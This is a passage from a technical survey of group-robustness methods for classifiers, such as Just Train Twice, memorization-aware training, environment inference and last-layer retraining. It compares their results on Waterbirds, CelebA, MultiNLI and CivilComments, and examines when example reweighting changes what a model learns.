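Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, 95% of the images are aligned, and the held-out predictions follow the background. For any image with a water background, the held-out prediction is "waterbird", which is correct 95% of the time, so $\bar p$ is 0.95 for "waterbird" and 0.05 for "landbird". The table describes these images while the final model gives both labels equal scores. The "push" is how strongly one image raises the final model's raw score for the correct label.

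| Bird on water | Ordinary loss | Ordinary push | Loss in MAT | Push in MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird (aligned) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Landbird (counterexample) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

In MAT, each counterexample affects the final model's training 19 times as much as an aligned image. Since there are 19 times as many aligned images, the two groups' effects on learning the background cancel out, and learning it doesn't lower the training loss. Learning to recognize the bird still does, because the bird agrees with the label in every image.

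The correction is needed because the held-out predictions may be far too confident. Without it, a held-out probability of 0.999 for "waterbird" would make each counterexample influence training 999 times as much as an aligned image, and the final model would begin to learn that water means landbird. Bayat and colleagues divide the raw scores by a number between 0.001 and 0.1, which makes the predictions nearly all-or-nothing, so the confidence in $\bar p$ comes mostly from the observed frequencies.

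They also measured memorization by estimating how much each training image affects the network's prediction on that same image. With ERM on Waterbirds, this effect was larger for counterexamples than for aligned images. With MAT, it was smaller overall and similar for both.

### Turning errors into groups

An earlier method infers groups from an ordinary first model. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from the idea that a prediction based on the core feature should mean the same thing in every part of the data. They look for a split into two parts, which they call environments, that breaks this rule as badly as possible for the first model:

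$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x), e_1] \neq \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x), e_2]$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the first model's output, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the two environments.

Suppose that the first model judges Waterbirds images only by background. It labels 1,241 training images "waterbird", of which 1,057 are waterbirds and 184 are landbirds. If all the waterbirds among these go into one environment and all the landbirds into the other, the prediction "waterbird" is always right in the first environment and always wrong in the second. Doing the same with the images it labels "landbird" puts all the aligned examples in one environment and all the counterexamples in the other. Creager and colleagues prove that no split breaks the rule more strongly when the first model relies only on the shortcut. (Other splits can break it equally strongly, including one that simply separates the two classes.)

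The algorithm gives each example a probability of belonging to each environment. It adjusts these probabilities to maximize a penalty from invariant risk minimization, a training method for finding features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. The penalty is large when rescaling the first model's outputs would noticeably change the loss within an environment. This would have been slow for CivilComments, so Creager and colleagues simply split the data into the first model's errors and its correct predictions, then passed these two environments to group DRO. Just Train Twice makes the same split but upweights the errors by a fixed factor.

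Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7% on Waterbirds and from 61.6% to 67.0% on CivilComments. Group DRO with the true groups scored 84.6% and 69.8%.

The method depends heavily on the first model. On Waterbirds, it worked better when that model had not finished training. On colored digits with few wrong labels, ERM learned shape instead of color, and the inferred environments led to poor results. A hand-written first model that used only color worked well at every level of label noise. Mishra and Liu (2022), in *Repeated Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, note that it is unclear how to find a suitable first model. They repeatedly retrain it on the larger inferred environment and infer the environments again, which should make it rely more on the shortcut each time.

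### Results without any group labels

Liu and colleagues found that group labels on the validation set were essential for tuning Just Train Twice and related methods. XRM's marks also cover the validation set, so they can replace the true group labels there. The table below gives worst-group accuracy from Bayat and colleagues' comparison, which includes two other methods that shift the final model's scores. Logit correction takes the shift from a model trained with generalized cross-entropy, and unsupervised logit adjustment takes it from a network pretrained without labels.

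| Group labels used | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Origin of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | Group DRO | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% | Pezeshki and colleagues |
| Validation only | ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 69.5% | Copied |
| Validation only | Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 50.3% | Copied |
| Validation only | Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 64.3% | Copied |
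| Validation only | Logit correction | 90.5% | 88.1% | – | 70.3% | Copied |
| Validation only | AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% | Copied |
| Validation only | MAT | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% | New |
| None | ERM | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% | Pezeshki and colleagues |
| None | Unsupervised logit adjustment | 86.1% | 86.5% | – | – | Copied |
| None | XRM with group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% | Pezeshki and colleagues |
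| None | MAT | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% | New |

Bayat and colleagues say they ran ERM and group DRO themselves, but their figures are identical to those Pezeshki and colleagues published earlier. Pezeshki and colleagues mark the row for ERM with validation labels as copied. Only the two MAT rows appear to be new.

The copied figures for CivilComments are particularly hard to compare. They are 64.3% for Just Train Twice and 69.5% for ERM, but Liu and colleagues reported 69.3% and 57.4% in their own paper. The two versions of the dataset may explain the difference.

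Pezeshki and colleagues also ran ERM themselves with validation group labels, and it scored 66.4% on Waterbirds, 55.1% on CelebA, 72.0% on MultiNLI and 74.0% on CivilComments. With the same labels, MAT scored 21.7 points higher on Waterbirds and 35.4 higher on CelebA, but only 2.6 higher on MultiNLI and no higher on CivilComments.

Without any group labels, MAT and XRM with group DRO both slightly exceed group DRO with the true groups on the two image datasets. Across all four datasets, MAT averages 79.8% and XRM with group DRO 80.4%, so using the probabilities instead of the marks brings no overall gain. On CivilComments, MAT is less than a point above ERM.

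Methods that rely on training errors do much worse without validation labels. In figures that Pezeshki and colleagues took from earlier work on CelebA, Just Train Twice falls from 81.1% to 48.3%, Learning from Failure from 77.2% to 53.0%, and environment inference from 77.8% to 41.7%. Without the labels, all three score below ERM's 54.3%.

Some newer methods still use group labels. *ProME* (2026) infers environments without group labels on the training set, but uses a group-labeled validation set to retrain the classifier, tune its settings and choose the final model.

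## What example weights change in the second training run

Giving some examples more weight does not always change what the final model learns. When Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO and ERM to convergence with the usual settings, both scored the same on CelebA's worst group. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that in some settings the weights have no effect on the final model.

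### Why the weights can drop out

The result covers any procedure that gives each example i a weight $w_i^{(t)}$ at step t and then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This includes the second run of Just Train Twice, where the weights stay fixed, and group DRO, where they change during training.

Suppose the model is linear, so its prediction for an input x is θ·x, and no training input is a linear combination of the others. The second condition requires at least as many parameters as examples. If the squared loss on every training example falls to zero, the final parameters depend on the training data and the starting point, but not on the example weights.

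The proof is short. With step size η, one step of training is

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_{i} w_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)}\!\cdot x_i - y_i\big)\, x_i$$

Each step adds some multiple of each training input to θ, and the weights affect only the size of these multiples. The total change in θ is therefore a linear combination of the training inputs. Only one such change fits every example. If there were two, their difference would be a linear combination of the inputs that is perpendicular to every input, and therefore to itself, so it must be zero.

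Two examples in three dimensions are enough to see this. Let $x_1 = (1, 1, 0)$ with label +1 and $x_2 = (0, 1, 1)$ with label −1, and start from θ = 0. The final parameters must have the form $a x_1 + b x_2$, and fitting both labels requires

$$2a + b = 1, \qquad a + 2b = -1$$

The solution is a = 1 and b = −1, which gives θ = (1, 0, −1). The example weights do not appear in the calculation. Adding any multiple of (1, −1, 1) to θ would fit the two examples equally well, but training never moves θ in that direction.

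The weights do affect the path training takes. The table shows the predictions for the two examples with a step size of 0.5, first with equal weights and then with nine times as much weight on the second example.

| Steps | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.25, −0.25 | −0.35, −0.85 |
| 10 | 0.94, −0.94 | 0.30, −0.96 |
| Limit | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |

After one step with unequal weights, the model has nearly fitted the second example, but its prediction for the first has moved away from its label. Both predictions come within 0.01 of their labels after 17 steps with equal weights and after 67 steps with unequal weights.

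Zhai and colleagues ran the same kind of test on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. A linear model with 784 parameters converged to the same solution under ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO.

### Wide networks and classification

Zhai and colleagues extend the theorem to fully connected networks, again with squared loss. As the network gets wider, the difference between its predictions with and without example weights shrinks to zero on any new input of bounded size. The proof relies on the tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network behaves almost like a linear model throughout training. It also requires a smooth activation function (which excludes ReLU), an output layer whose weights start at zero, a small learning rate, and example weights that converge to positive values. The theorem does not strictly apply to the benchmark networks, ResNet-50 and BERT,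 because they are not fully connected and learn new features during training.

For classification with the usual logistic loss there is a parallel result, but only for linear models. This loss never quite reaches zero, so the parameters keep growing, and what converges is their direction. Zhai and colleagues show that the limit is the maximum-margin classifier, the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for parameters of a given size. The weights drop out again, for a reason that is easy to see from the loss. At a large margin m the logistic loss is about $e^{-m}$, and multiplying it by an upweight factor λ gives

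$$\lambda e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log\lambda)}$$

Upweighting an example by a factor of 100 is therefore like subtracting 4.6 from its margin, which matters a great deal when margins are around 5 but hardly at all when they are around 500.

Training can take a very long time to reach the maximum-margin solution. Hill and colleagues retrained the last layer of several networks for ten times the usual number of steps without reaching it. The identical CelebA scores suggest that weights can lose their effect much sooner, so the theorem probably predicts the direction of the effect better than its timing.

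### Stopping early and regularising

Example weights can stop mattering if training runs long enough, but the methods in use do not appear to train that long. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice set its ℓ2 penalty, which grows with the squared size of the model's parameters, to 1. This was 10,000 times the penalty in Liu and colleagues' ERM baseline. On MultiNLI, they used no penalty but trained for at most five epochs. On every dataset, they kept the version of the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

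Zhai and colleagues accept that a penalty can preserve the effect of the weights, but only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. For wide networks with squared loss, they show that if the training loss still falls below some small ε, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most about √ε. In the digit experiment, a penalty of 0.1 changed nothing, but with a penalty of 10 the training loss stayed above zero and the three methods ended at different parameters. They concede that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but cite large comparisons on real applications in which these methods rarely beat ERM even with early stopping.

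Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) study how the weights affect learning before training converges in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. When each class was weighted by the inverse of its frequency, the network learned all of these distinctions by about step 70.

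To explain this, they analyse a simplified model in which every example's internal representation is free to move. It learns each distinction at a time inversely proportional to that distinction's strength in the table of labels, and common classes produce stronger distinctions. If common classes are R times as large as rare ones, the delay between the first and last distinction, as a multiple of the time to the first, is

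$$\text{unweighted: } \sqrt{R}-1, \qquad \text{weighted: } \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{R+1}}{\sqrt{R}+1}-1$$

The weights are inversely proportional to the square root of class frequency. With R = 100, the delay is 9 without weights and about 0.29 with them. The weighted delay never exceeds 0.41 for any R. Training reaches the same solution with or without the weights. The analysis concerns rare classes and training data, so applying it to rare groups within a class, such as waterbirds on land, is an extrapolation.

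### Changing the data or the loss

The theorem assumes that every weight stays positive, so it doesn't apply when examples are discarded. In the two-example case, training on $x_2$ alone leads to θ = (0, −0.5, −0.5) instead of (1, 0, −1). This model predicts −0.5 for $x_1$, which has the wrong sign. Subsampling therefore has a lasting effect where upweighting does not, but it wastes data. On Waterbirds, cutting every group to the size of the smallest would leave only 224 images.

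Another option is a loss that falls more slowly as the margin grows. Zhai and colleagues discuss one that behaves like $1/m^{a}$ at large margins m, for some positive a. Upweighting an example by λ then has the same effect as dividing its margin by $\lambda^{1/a}$. With λ = 100 and a = 2, an upweighted example needs ten times the margin of an ordinary one to reach the same loss, and this ratio does not shrink as the margins grow.

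Some methods, including product of experts and memorization-aware training, shift the model's outputs. At large margins, adding a constant to an output is equivalent to weighting the loss. Zhai and colleagues note that additive shifts affect the course of training but not the solution it reaches, whereas dividing the outputs by a different number for each class changes that solution. The effect of the shifts in memorization-aware training would presumably also fade if the final model trained for long enough without a penalty.

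### When the last layer cannot fit everything

The second run can also retrain only the network's last layer, a linear classifier on the features that the fixed earlier layers compute. If there are many more examples than features, this layer usually can't fit all of them, and the example weights then affect the classifier it learns, however long it trains.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, work out how large the weights should be. They consider two classes with the same bell-shaped spread around different centres, and train a linear classifier with squared loss. If π is the share of the rarer class and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the two classes have equal error when the rarer one has the weight

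$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

The first term is the ratio of the class sizes, which is the usual choice of weight. If the rarer class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, that ratio is 4, but the formula gives a weight of 7. Once δ reaches 2π, no finite weight equalises the errors.

In this setting, weighting also beats subsampling. With the numbers above and class centres four standard deviations apart, the paper's formulas give an error of about 5.5% on each class with the best weight and 9.1% after cutting the larger class to the size of the smaller. When Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer of image classifiers, the best weight for smaller retraining sets was again larger than the class ratio.

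### Automatic feature reweighting

AFR, the method introduced in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, combines last-layer retraining with held-out mistakes. It has three steps:

1. Split the training data at random into 80% and 20%, and train a network on the larger part with ERM until it converges.
2. Run this network on the smaller part and record $\hat p_i$, the probability that it gives to the correct label of each example.
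3. Freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on the smaller part with a weighted loss.

Because these predictions are all on held-out examples, step 1 needs no carefully chosen stopping point. The loss in step 3 uses the AFR weights given earlier, rescaled to sum to one:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \omega_i\, \ell_i(\phi) + \kappa\,\lVert \phi - \hat\phi \rVert^2, \qquad \omega_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i} e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} \beta_{y_j} e^{-\gamma \hat p_j}}$$

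Here φ is the new last layer, $\hat\phi$ is the old one and M is the number of examples in the smaller part. As before, β balances the classes and the exponential adds weight to poorly predicted examples. The penalty, with strength κ, keeps the new layer close to the old one to preserve performance on the aligned examples. The weights stay fixed during retraining.

Suppose γ = 4.4 and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.05 for a waterbird on land and 0.95 for a landbird on land. The exponential makes the waterbird's weight about 52 times the landbird's. Waterbirds are also 3.3 times rarer, which raises the ratio to about 170. With this γ, each of the four groups in Waterbirds had between 15% and 31% of the total weight, compared with 13% to 48% in the reconstruction of Just Train Twice's second training set.

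The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses. AFR builds on deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group, so it needs group labels for those data. The last dataset contains chest X-rays from two sources, and the shortcut is to predict pneumonia from the source.

| Dataset | AFR | DFR |
|---|---|---|
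| Waterbirds | 90.4% (94.2%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| CelebA | 82.0% (91.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MultiNLI | 73.4% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | 68.7% (89.8%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |
| Chest X-rays | 56.0% (70.1%) | 59.8% (64.2%) |

On the X-rays, ERM scored 95.3% on average and 4.4% on the worst group. AFR matches or beats Just Train Twice on worst-group accuracy everywhere except CivilComments, where it is 0.6 points behind, and it loses less average accuracy on the two image benchmarks. AFR added an average of 6% to ERM's training time. Just Train Twice added 205%, because its heavily penalised first model converges slowly and its second training set contains many repeated examples.

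AFR depends only modestly on early stopping and the penalty, the safeguards that Zhai and colleagues' theorem implies are important. Without early stopping in step 3, worst-group accuracy was 89.9% on Waterbirds and 80.0% on CelebA, and without the penalty it was 90.1% and 81.3%. The drop was larger on MultiNLI, where accuracy fell to 71.1% in each case. The Waterbirds result is a little surprising, because the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 inputs and the smaller part of the data contains only about 959 images, so the layer may be able to fit them all. But even without early stopping it trained for only 500 steps, which is probably too few for the effect of the example weights to disappear.

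On CelebA, the first model's errors do not separate blond men from blond women well enough to balance the groups. The model gives low probabilities to the correct label for both, and there are about 16 times as many blond women, so a weight large enough to help the men gives the women far too much influence. In the AFR experiments, even a small network trained solely to balance the groups, using the first model's probabilities and the true label to choose weights, could not do so. Weights based on the true group sizes raised worst-group accuracy to about 86%.

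### Features the network already has

DFR comes close to or slightly exceeds group DRO on three of the four usual benchmarks while changing only the last layer. The network must therefore have learned most of what it needs to recognise the core feature during ordinary training, and much of its apparent failure to learn about waterbirds on land comes from a final layer that relies too heavily on the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues found much the same, though to a lesser extent, on their staircase and combined-image datasets.

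The examples for retraining should be new to the network. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) trained a network on 70% of the Waterbirds training data, then used group DRO to retrain the last layer on the other 30%. When they plotted the network's features, the counterexamples stood out more clearly among images it had not seen than among those it had trained on. This makes sense if the network has memorized its training images, because their features then reflect labels it could not have predicted for a new image.

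LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found that balancing only the classes when retraining the last layer could be enough to improve worst-group accuracy. Retraining on held-out data with the original class balance gave 41.9% on CelebA and 57.6% on the four-group version of CivilComments. Sampling the classes equally raised these to 73.7% and 80.4%. They also tried splitting the training data, using 95% for ERM and 5% to retrain the last layer. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced ERM on all the data. They called this a "free lunch" because both parts had the same group imbalance and the method used no extra labels.

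LaBonte and Muthukumar later re-examined the result with Hill and others. They found that on CelebA and CivilComments, the ERM baseline's class-balancing method had itself lowered worst-group accuracy, leaving retraining more room to improve it. When they controlled the group balance directly, retraining the last layer clearly helped only if the held-out data were better balanced than the original training data. In that case, it scored about as well as ERM trained from the start on data with the better balance.

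A small experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the same conclusion for full retraining. When they replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The benefit of the weights came almost entirely from the mix of groups in the error set rather than from the specific images.

Last-layer retraining can fail when correcting the errors requires features that the network lacks. LaBonte and colleagues also fine-tuned the last layer on only the held-out examples with the highest loss. On MultiNLI, the network's accuracy on these examples was as low as 0%, which suggests that its existing features could not separate them, although worst-group accuracy on new data still rose to 72.2%. On CivilComments, the same approach reached a worst-group accuracy of only 62.7%, compared with 79.1% when they selected examples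 on which the fully trained network disagreed with an earlier version. The worst group's accuracy fell during training on that dataset, so an early model's mistakes did not predict well what the final network would get wrong.

### Fixed and changing weights

Just Train Twice and AFR choose their weights once. A natural alternative is to keep asking which examples are hardest for the current model, as boosting and hard-example mining do. The standard version of this idea minimises the conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

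$$\max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell_i(\theta) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i w_i = 1, \quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{cn}$$

The best w gives the largest permitted weight to the examples with the highest loss, so the objective equals the average loss of the hardest fraction c. With ten examples and c = 0.2, the two hardest each get a weight of 1/2 and the other eight get 0. CVaR DRO trains the model to minimize this average, and finds the hardest examples again at every step.

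This is attractive in theory because the hardest fraction c has an average loss at least as high as that of any group making up that share of the data or more. A low CVaR therefore means a low average loss for every such group, even if no one has identified the groups. In Liu and colleagues' tests, however, CVaR DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds, 64.4% on CelebA, 68.0% on MultiNLI and 60.5% on CivilComments. It beat ERM by more than about three points only on CelebA.

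To test whether the constant updating was to blame, they added it to Just Train Twice. They trained the first model on Waterbirds for 50 epochs and began the second run as usual, but replaced the error set with the current model's errors every K epochs. They retuned the other settings for each K.

| Epochs between updates (K) | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
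| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that keeping the error set fixed appears to be critical. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, that frequent updates hurt performance. Updating every 50 epochs gave a better result than the standard method, which never updates and reached 86.7%.

On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of the hardest fraction of examples, which CVaR DRO emphasises, depending on the point in training. They made up 19% of Just Train Twice's error set. The hardest fraction sometimes included as few as 20% of these images, while the fixed error set contained nearly 90%. On CelebA, blond men were slightly more concentrated in the hardest fraction than in the error set, but the best value of c, the size of that fraction, was under 1% of the data, so the fraction covered only 13% of them.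 On MultiNLI, the worst group's share of the hardest fraction declined steadily during training.

The swings on Waterbirds are expected when the model's current losses determine the example weights. Once the model has learned the waterbirds on land, their loss falls and they drop out of the hardest fraction. The shortcut then becomes useful again, and the model can go back to relying on it until those images re-enter the hardest fraction. Group DRO avoids some of this by keeping one weight per group and changing it gradually, but it needs group labels. Learning from Failure also updates its weights constantly, but it compares the final model with a second model that keeps relying on the shortcut, so a counterexample does not lose its weight simply because the final model has learned it.

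## Gains over tuned baselines, and the need for group labels

The gains reported for Just Train Twice depend on the ERM model used for comparison. Liu and colleagues tried only three combinations of learning rate and penalty for that model on each image dataset. When other researchers searched more widely, ERM improved a lot and most of Just Train Twice's advantage disappeared.

### Fifty settings for every method

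Idrissi and colleagues reran ERM, Just Train Twice and group DRO alongside four simple ways of balancing the data. Two sample the training examples so that every class, or every group, appears equally often. The other two discard examples until every class, or every group, is the size of the smallest.

For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and trained each five times, for 7,000 runs in all. They varied the learning rate, the penalty and the batch size, and for Just Train Twice also the upweight factor and the length of the first run. They then chose the combination and epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The table gives the worst-group accuracy on test data.

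| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class-balanced sampling | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Discarding to equal classes | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group-balanced sampling | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
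| Discarding to equal groups | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Just Train Twice beat ERM by 0.6 points on average, closing about 9% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, while class-balanced sampling closed 39%. The 2021 paper that introduced Just Train Twice reported closing 75% of the gap. All of the method's average gain came from CivilComments, where the misclassified examples it upweights are roughly the toxic comments, and class balancing does equally well.

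Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The five runs of Just Train Twice on CelebA had a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Among the methods that train without group labels, Idrissi and colleagues found only one statistically significant difference, which was that discarding examples to equalize the classes performed poorly on CivilComments.

The comparison may also be a little unfair to Just Train Twice, because it has more settings to tune. On the image datasets, the search space had 105 combinations for ERM and 1,890 for Just Train Twice, so fifty draws can cover almost half of the ERM combinations but less than 3% of those for Just Train Twice. This could be why the replication reached only 75.6% on CelebA, where the original paper reported 81.1%. But a user who can try only a limited number of settings faces the same difficulty. Each epoch of Just Train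 Twice also took 1.9 times as long as one of ERM.

### From 47.2% to 79.7% on CelebA

The largest change was in ERM's own score on CelebA, which Liu and colleagues had reported as 47.2%. Both teams used the same pretrained network, selected their models in the same way, and ended up with a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 128. However, the penalty on large parameters was 0.0001 in the original and 0.1 in the replication.

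Liu and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.1, but only with a learning rate one-tenth of the replication's. In plain gradient descent, the penalty shrinks the parameters at each step by a fraction equal to the penalty times the learning rate. In the replication's best setting, that product was ten times the largest in the original search.

The strong penalty looks like the main cause, although Idrissi and colleagues did not isolate it. Their five best ERM settings on CelebA all had a penalty of 0.1 and scored between 75% and 81%, so the result did not come from one lucky run. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, tried 16 ERM settings without varying the penalty and got a worst-group accuracy of 57.6% on CelebA. A strong penalty is not enough by itself, though, since it did not help when Sagawa and colleagues trained ERM to convergence.

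Stopping training at the right time also helps. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with the weakest penalty and no early stopping, ERM's average over the four datasets fell by 9.4 points. Batch size may have contributed to ERM's rise from 72.6% to 85.5% on Waterbirds. The best setting used 4 images per update, whereas Liu and colleagues had fixed the batch size at 64.

Tuning an ERM model therefore counters the shortcut somewhat, because it uses group labels to pick the model that happens to rely on the shortcut least from 50 settings and dozens of epochs.

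### Class balancing as a baseline

On CelebA, Waterbirds and CivilComments, ERM does worst on a group from the rarer class, so a method can raise worst-group accuracy just by making the model predict that class more often.

Sampling CelebA's two classes equally often raises the share of blond people from 24% to 65% among women and from 2% to 11% among men. This multiplies the odds of being blond by the same number for both groups, so the shortcut stays equally strong, much as it did in Just Train Twice's reweighted data. Class-balanced sampling beat ERM on CelebA by 3.2 points in the replication and by 24.6 points in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where ERM was weaker.

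A higher worst-group score on these three datasets is therefore poor evidence that a method identified the training examples where a shortcut fails. The method must first beat class balancing, which needs only the class labels already in every training set.

MultiNLI has equal classes, so class balancing can do almost nothing there. Class balancing scored 68.0%, against 67.6% for ERM and 67.5% for Just Train Twice. Group DRO reached 78.0%, 8.4 points above any other method, so there was room to improve. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does well because the negation shortcut applies to few sentence pairs. Balancing the groups completely is a drastic response to such a mild correlation and wastes much of the data, while group DRO can adjust the weights more gently.

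How the classes are balanced also matters. Cutting the landbirds in Waterbirds down to the number of waterbirds leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, which removes counterexamples the model needs. Class-balanced sampling keeps them all, but its worst-group accuracy tends to peak early and then decline.

Some of these benchmarks may be too easy. Discarding images until the four Waterbirds groups are equal in size leaves 224 of 4,795 images, and a model trained on those scored 89.1%, the best result of any method on the dataset. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the weighting methods make poor use of the rest of the data. They also question whether the benchmarks represent a real problem.

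### Choosing settings without group labels

All of the scores above come from models selected using group labels. Liu and colleagues tested choosing the settings by average validation accuracy instead. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
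| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

Average accuracy is a bad guide for tuning because the worst group hardly affects it. With each group weighted by its share of the Waterbirds training data, raising accuracy on waterbirds on land from 72.6% to 86.7% adds only 0.16 points to the average. Losing a quarter of a point on landbirds on land cancels that gain. Tuning for the average therefore favors models that keep the shortcut. Liu and colleagues found that such tuning typically selected weaker penalties and longer training, conditions under which upweighting loses its effect.

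The replication also found that every method did worse without group labels in the validation set. The four-dataset average fell by 15.6 points to 57.9% for ERM, by 19.7 points to 54.4% for Just Train Twice, and by 13.1 points to 63.1% for class-balanced sampling, which put Just Train Twice below ERM. Even group DRO, which had group labels for all its training data, fell to 65.6%. ERM with group labels only for validation scored 73.5%, which is why Idrissi and colleagues argue that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training one.

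Without group labels, however, one can still use criteria other than average accuracy to decide when to stop training. Yang and colleagues compared 14 stopping criteria. Averaged over 12 datasets, stopping at the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 10.2 points below that of the best possible choice. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst *class* reduced the gap to 2.4 points.

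Choosing models by worst-class instead of worst-group accuracy is easy and useful, but it works less well for Just Train Twice than for most methods. In the same benchmark, it lowered Just Train Twice's score from 66.0% to 48.3% on CelebA and from 64.3% to 51.0% on CivilComments, while ERM's scores did not change. On CelebA, this is probably because 94% of the blond people are women, so a model can do very well on the blond class while failing on blond men.

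### How many labels, and who can provide them

The validation sets in these benchmarks are between 2 and 10 times smaller than the training sets. Liu and colleagues also tuned Just Train Twice on random fractions of them:

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

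(The caption in their paper places the drop at one twentieth on CelebA, but the numbers put it on Waterbirds.)

One tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, and one twentieth is about 60. Only about seven of those 60 would be waterbirds on land, so a single image changes the measured accuracy on that group by 14 points, and the choice of settings depends partly on chance. On CelebA, one twentieth is still 993 images but would include only eight or nine blond men. The identical scores for the three larger sizes suggest that the same settings were chosen each time, so the CelebA result may be due as much to a shortage of good candidate settings as to the method needing little data.

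One objection is that labeling groups, even in 119 images, requires already knowing what the shortcut is. Someone who knows that could also label the training data or collect more counterexamples, and would have little need for a method whose appeal is that it finds the exceptions by itself. Liu and colleagues concede that the user has to know about the shortcut and define the groups accordingly, and that this may be hard in real applications.

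The usual reply is that a few labels take little work to collect. This is true, and a good reason to use Just Train Twice when the shortcut is known but annotation is expensive. One person can label the identities in 100 forum comments in an afternoon, but labeling the whole CivilComments training set would take far longer. Finding enough counterexamples to train on can also take much more labeling than tuning does. To collect the 56 waterbirds on land for the balanced set of 224 images, someone would have to look through all 1,113 waterbirds.

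But the reply does not help with a shortcut nobody has thought of. A validation set labeled by gender can show whether a hair-color model fails on blond men, but not whether it fails on, say, photographs taken indoors. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on another, and tuning against a single labeled attribute would not reveal this. The methods that infer groups from held-out mistakes are meant to avoid the problem by using no group labels.

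### Twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues ran 20 methods on 12 datasets, training over 10,000 models. They tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each method on each dataset, then repeated the best one with three random seeds. The table shows worst-group accuracy for four of the methods, which had group labels in the validation set for tuning but none in the training set. For datasets without group labels, it shows worst-class accuracy.

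| Dataset | Task | ERM | Just Train Twice | Learning from Failure | Class-balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | 69.1% | 71.0% | 74.7% | 70.0% |
| CelebA | Blond or not | 57.6% | 66.0% | 53.0% | 82.2% |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | 63.2% | 64.3% | 50.3% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | 69.5% | 68.4% | 63.6% | 67.5% |
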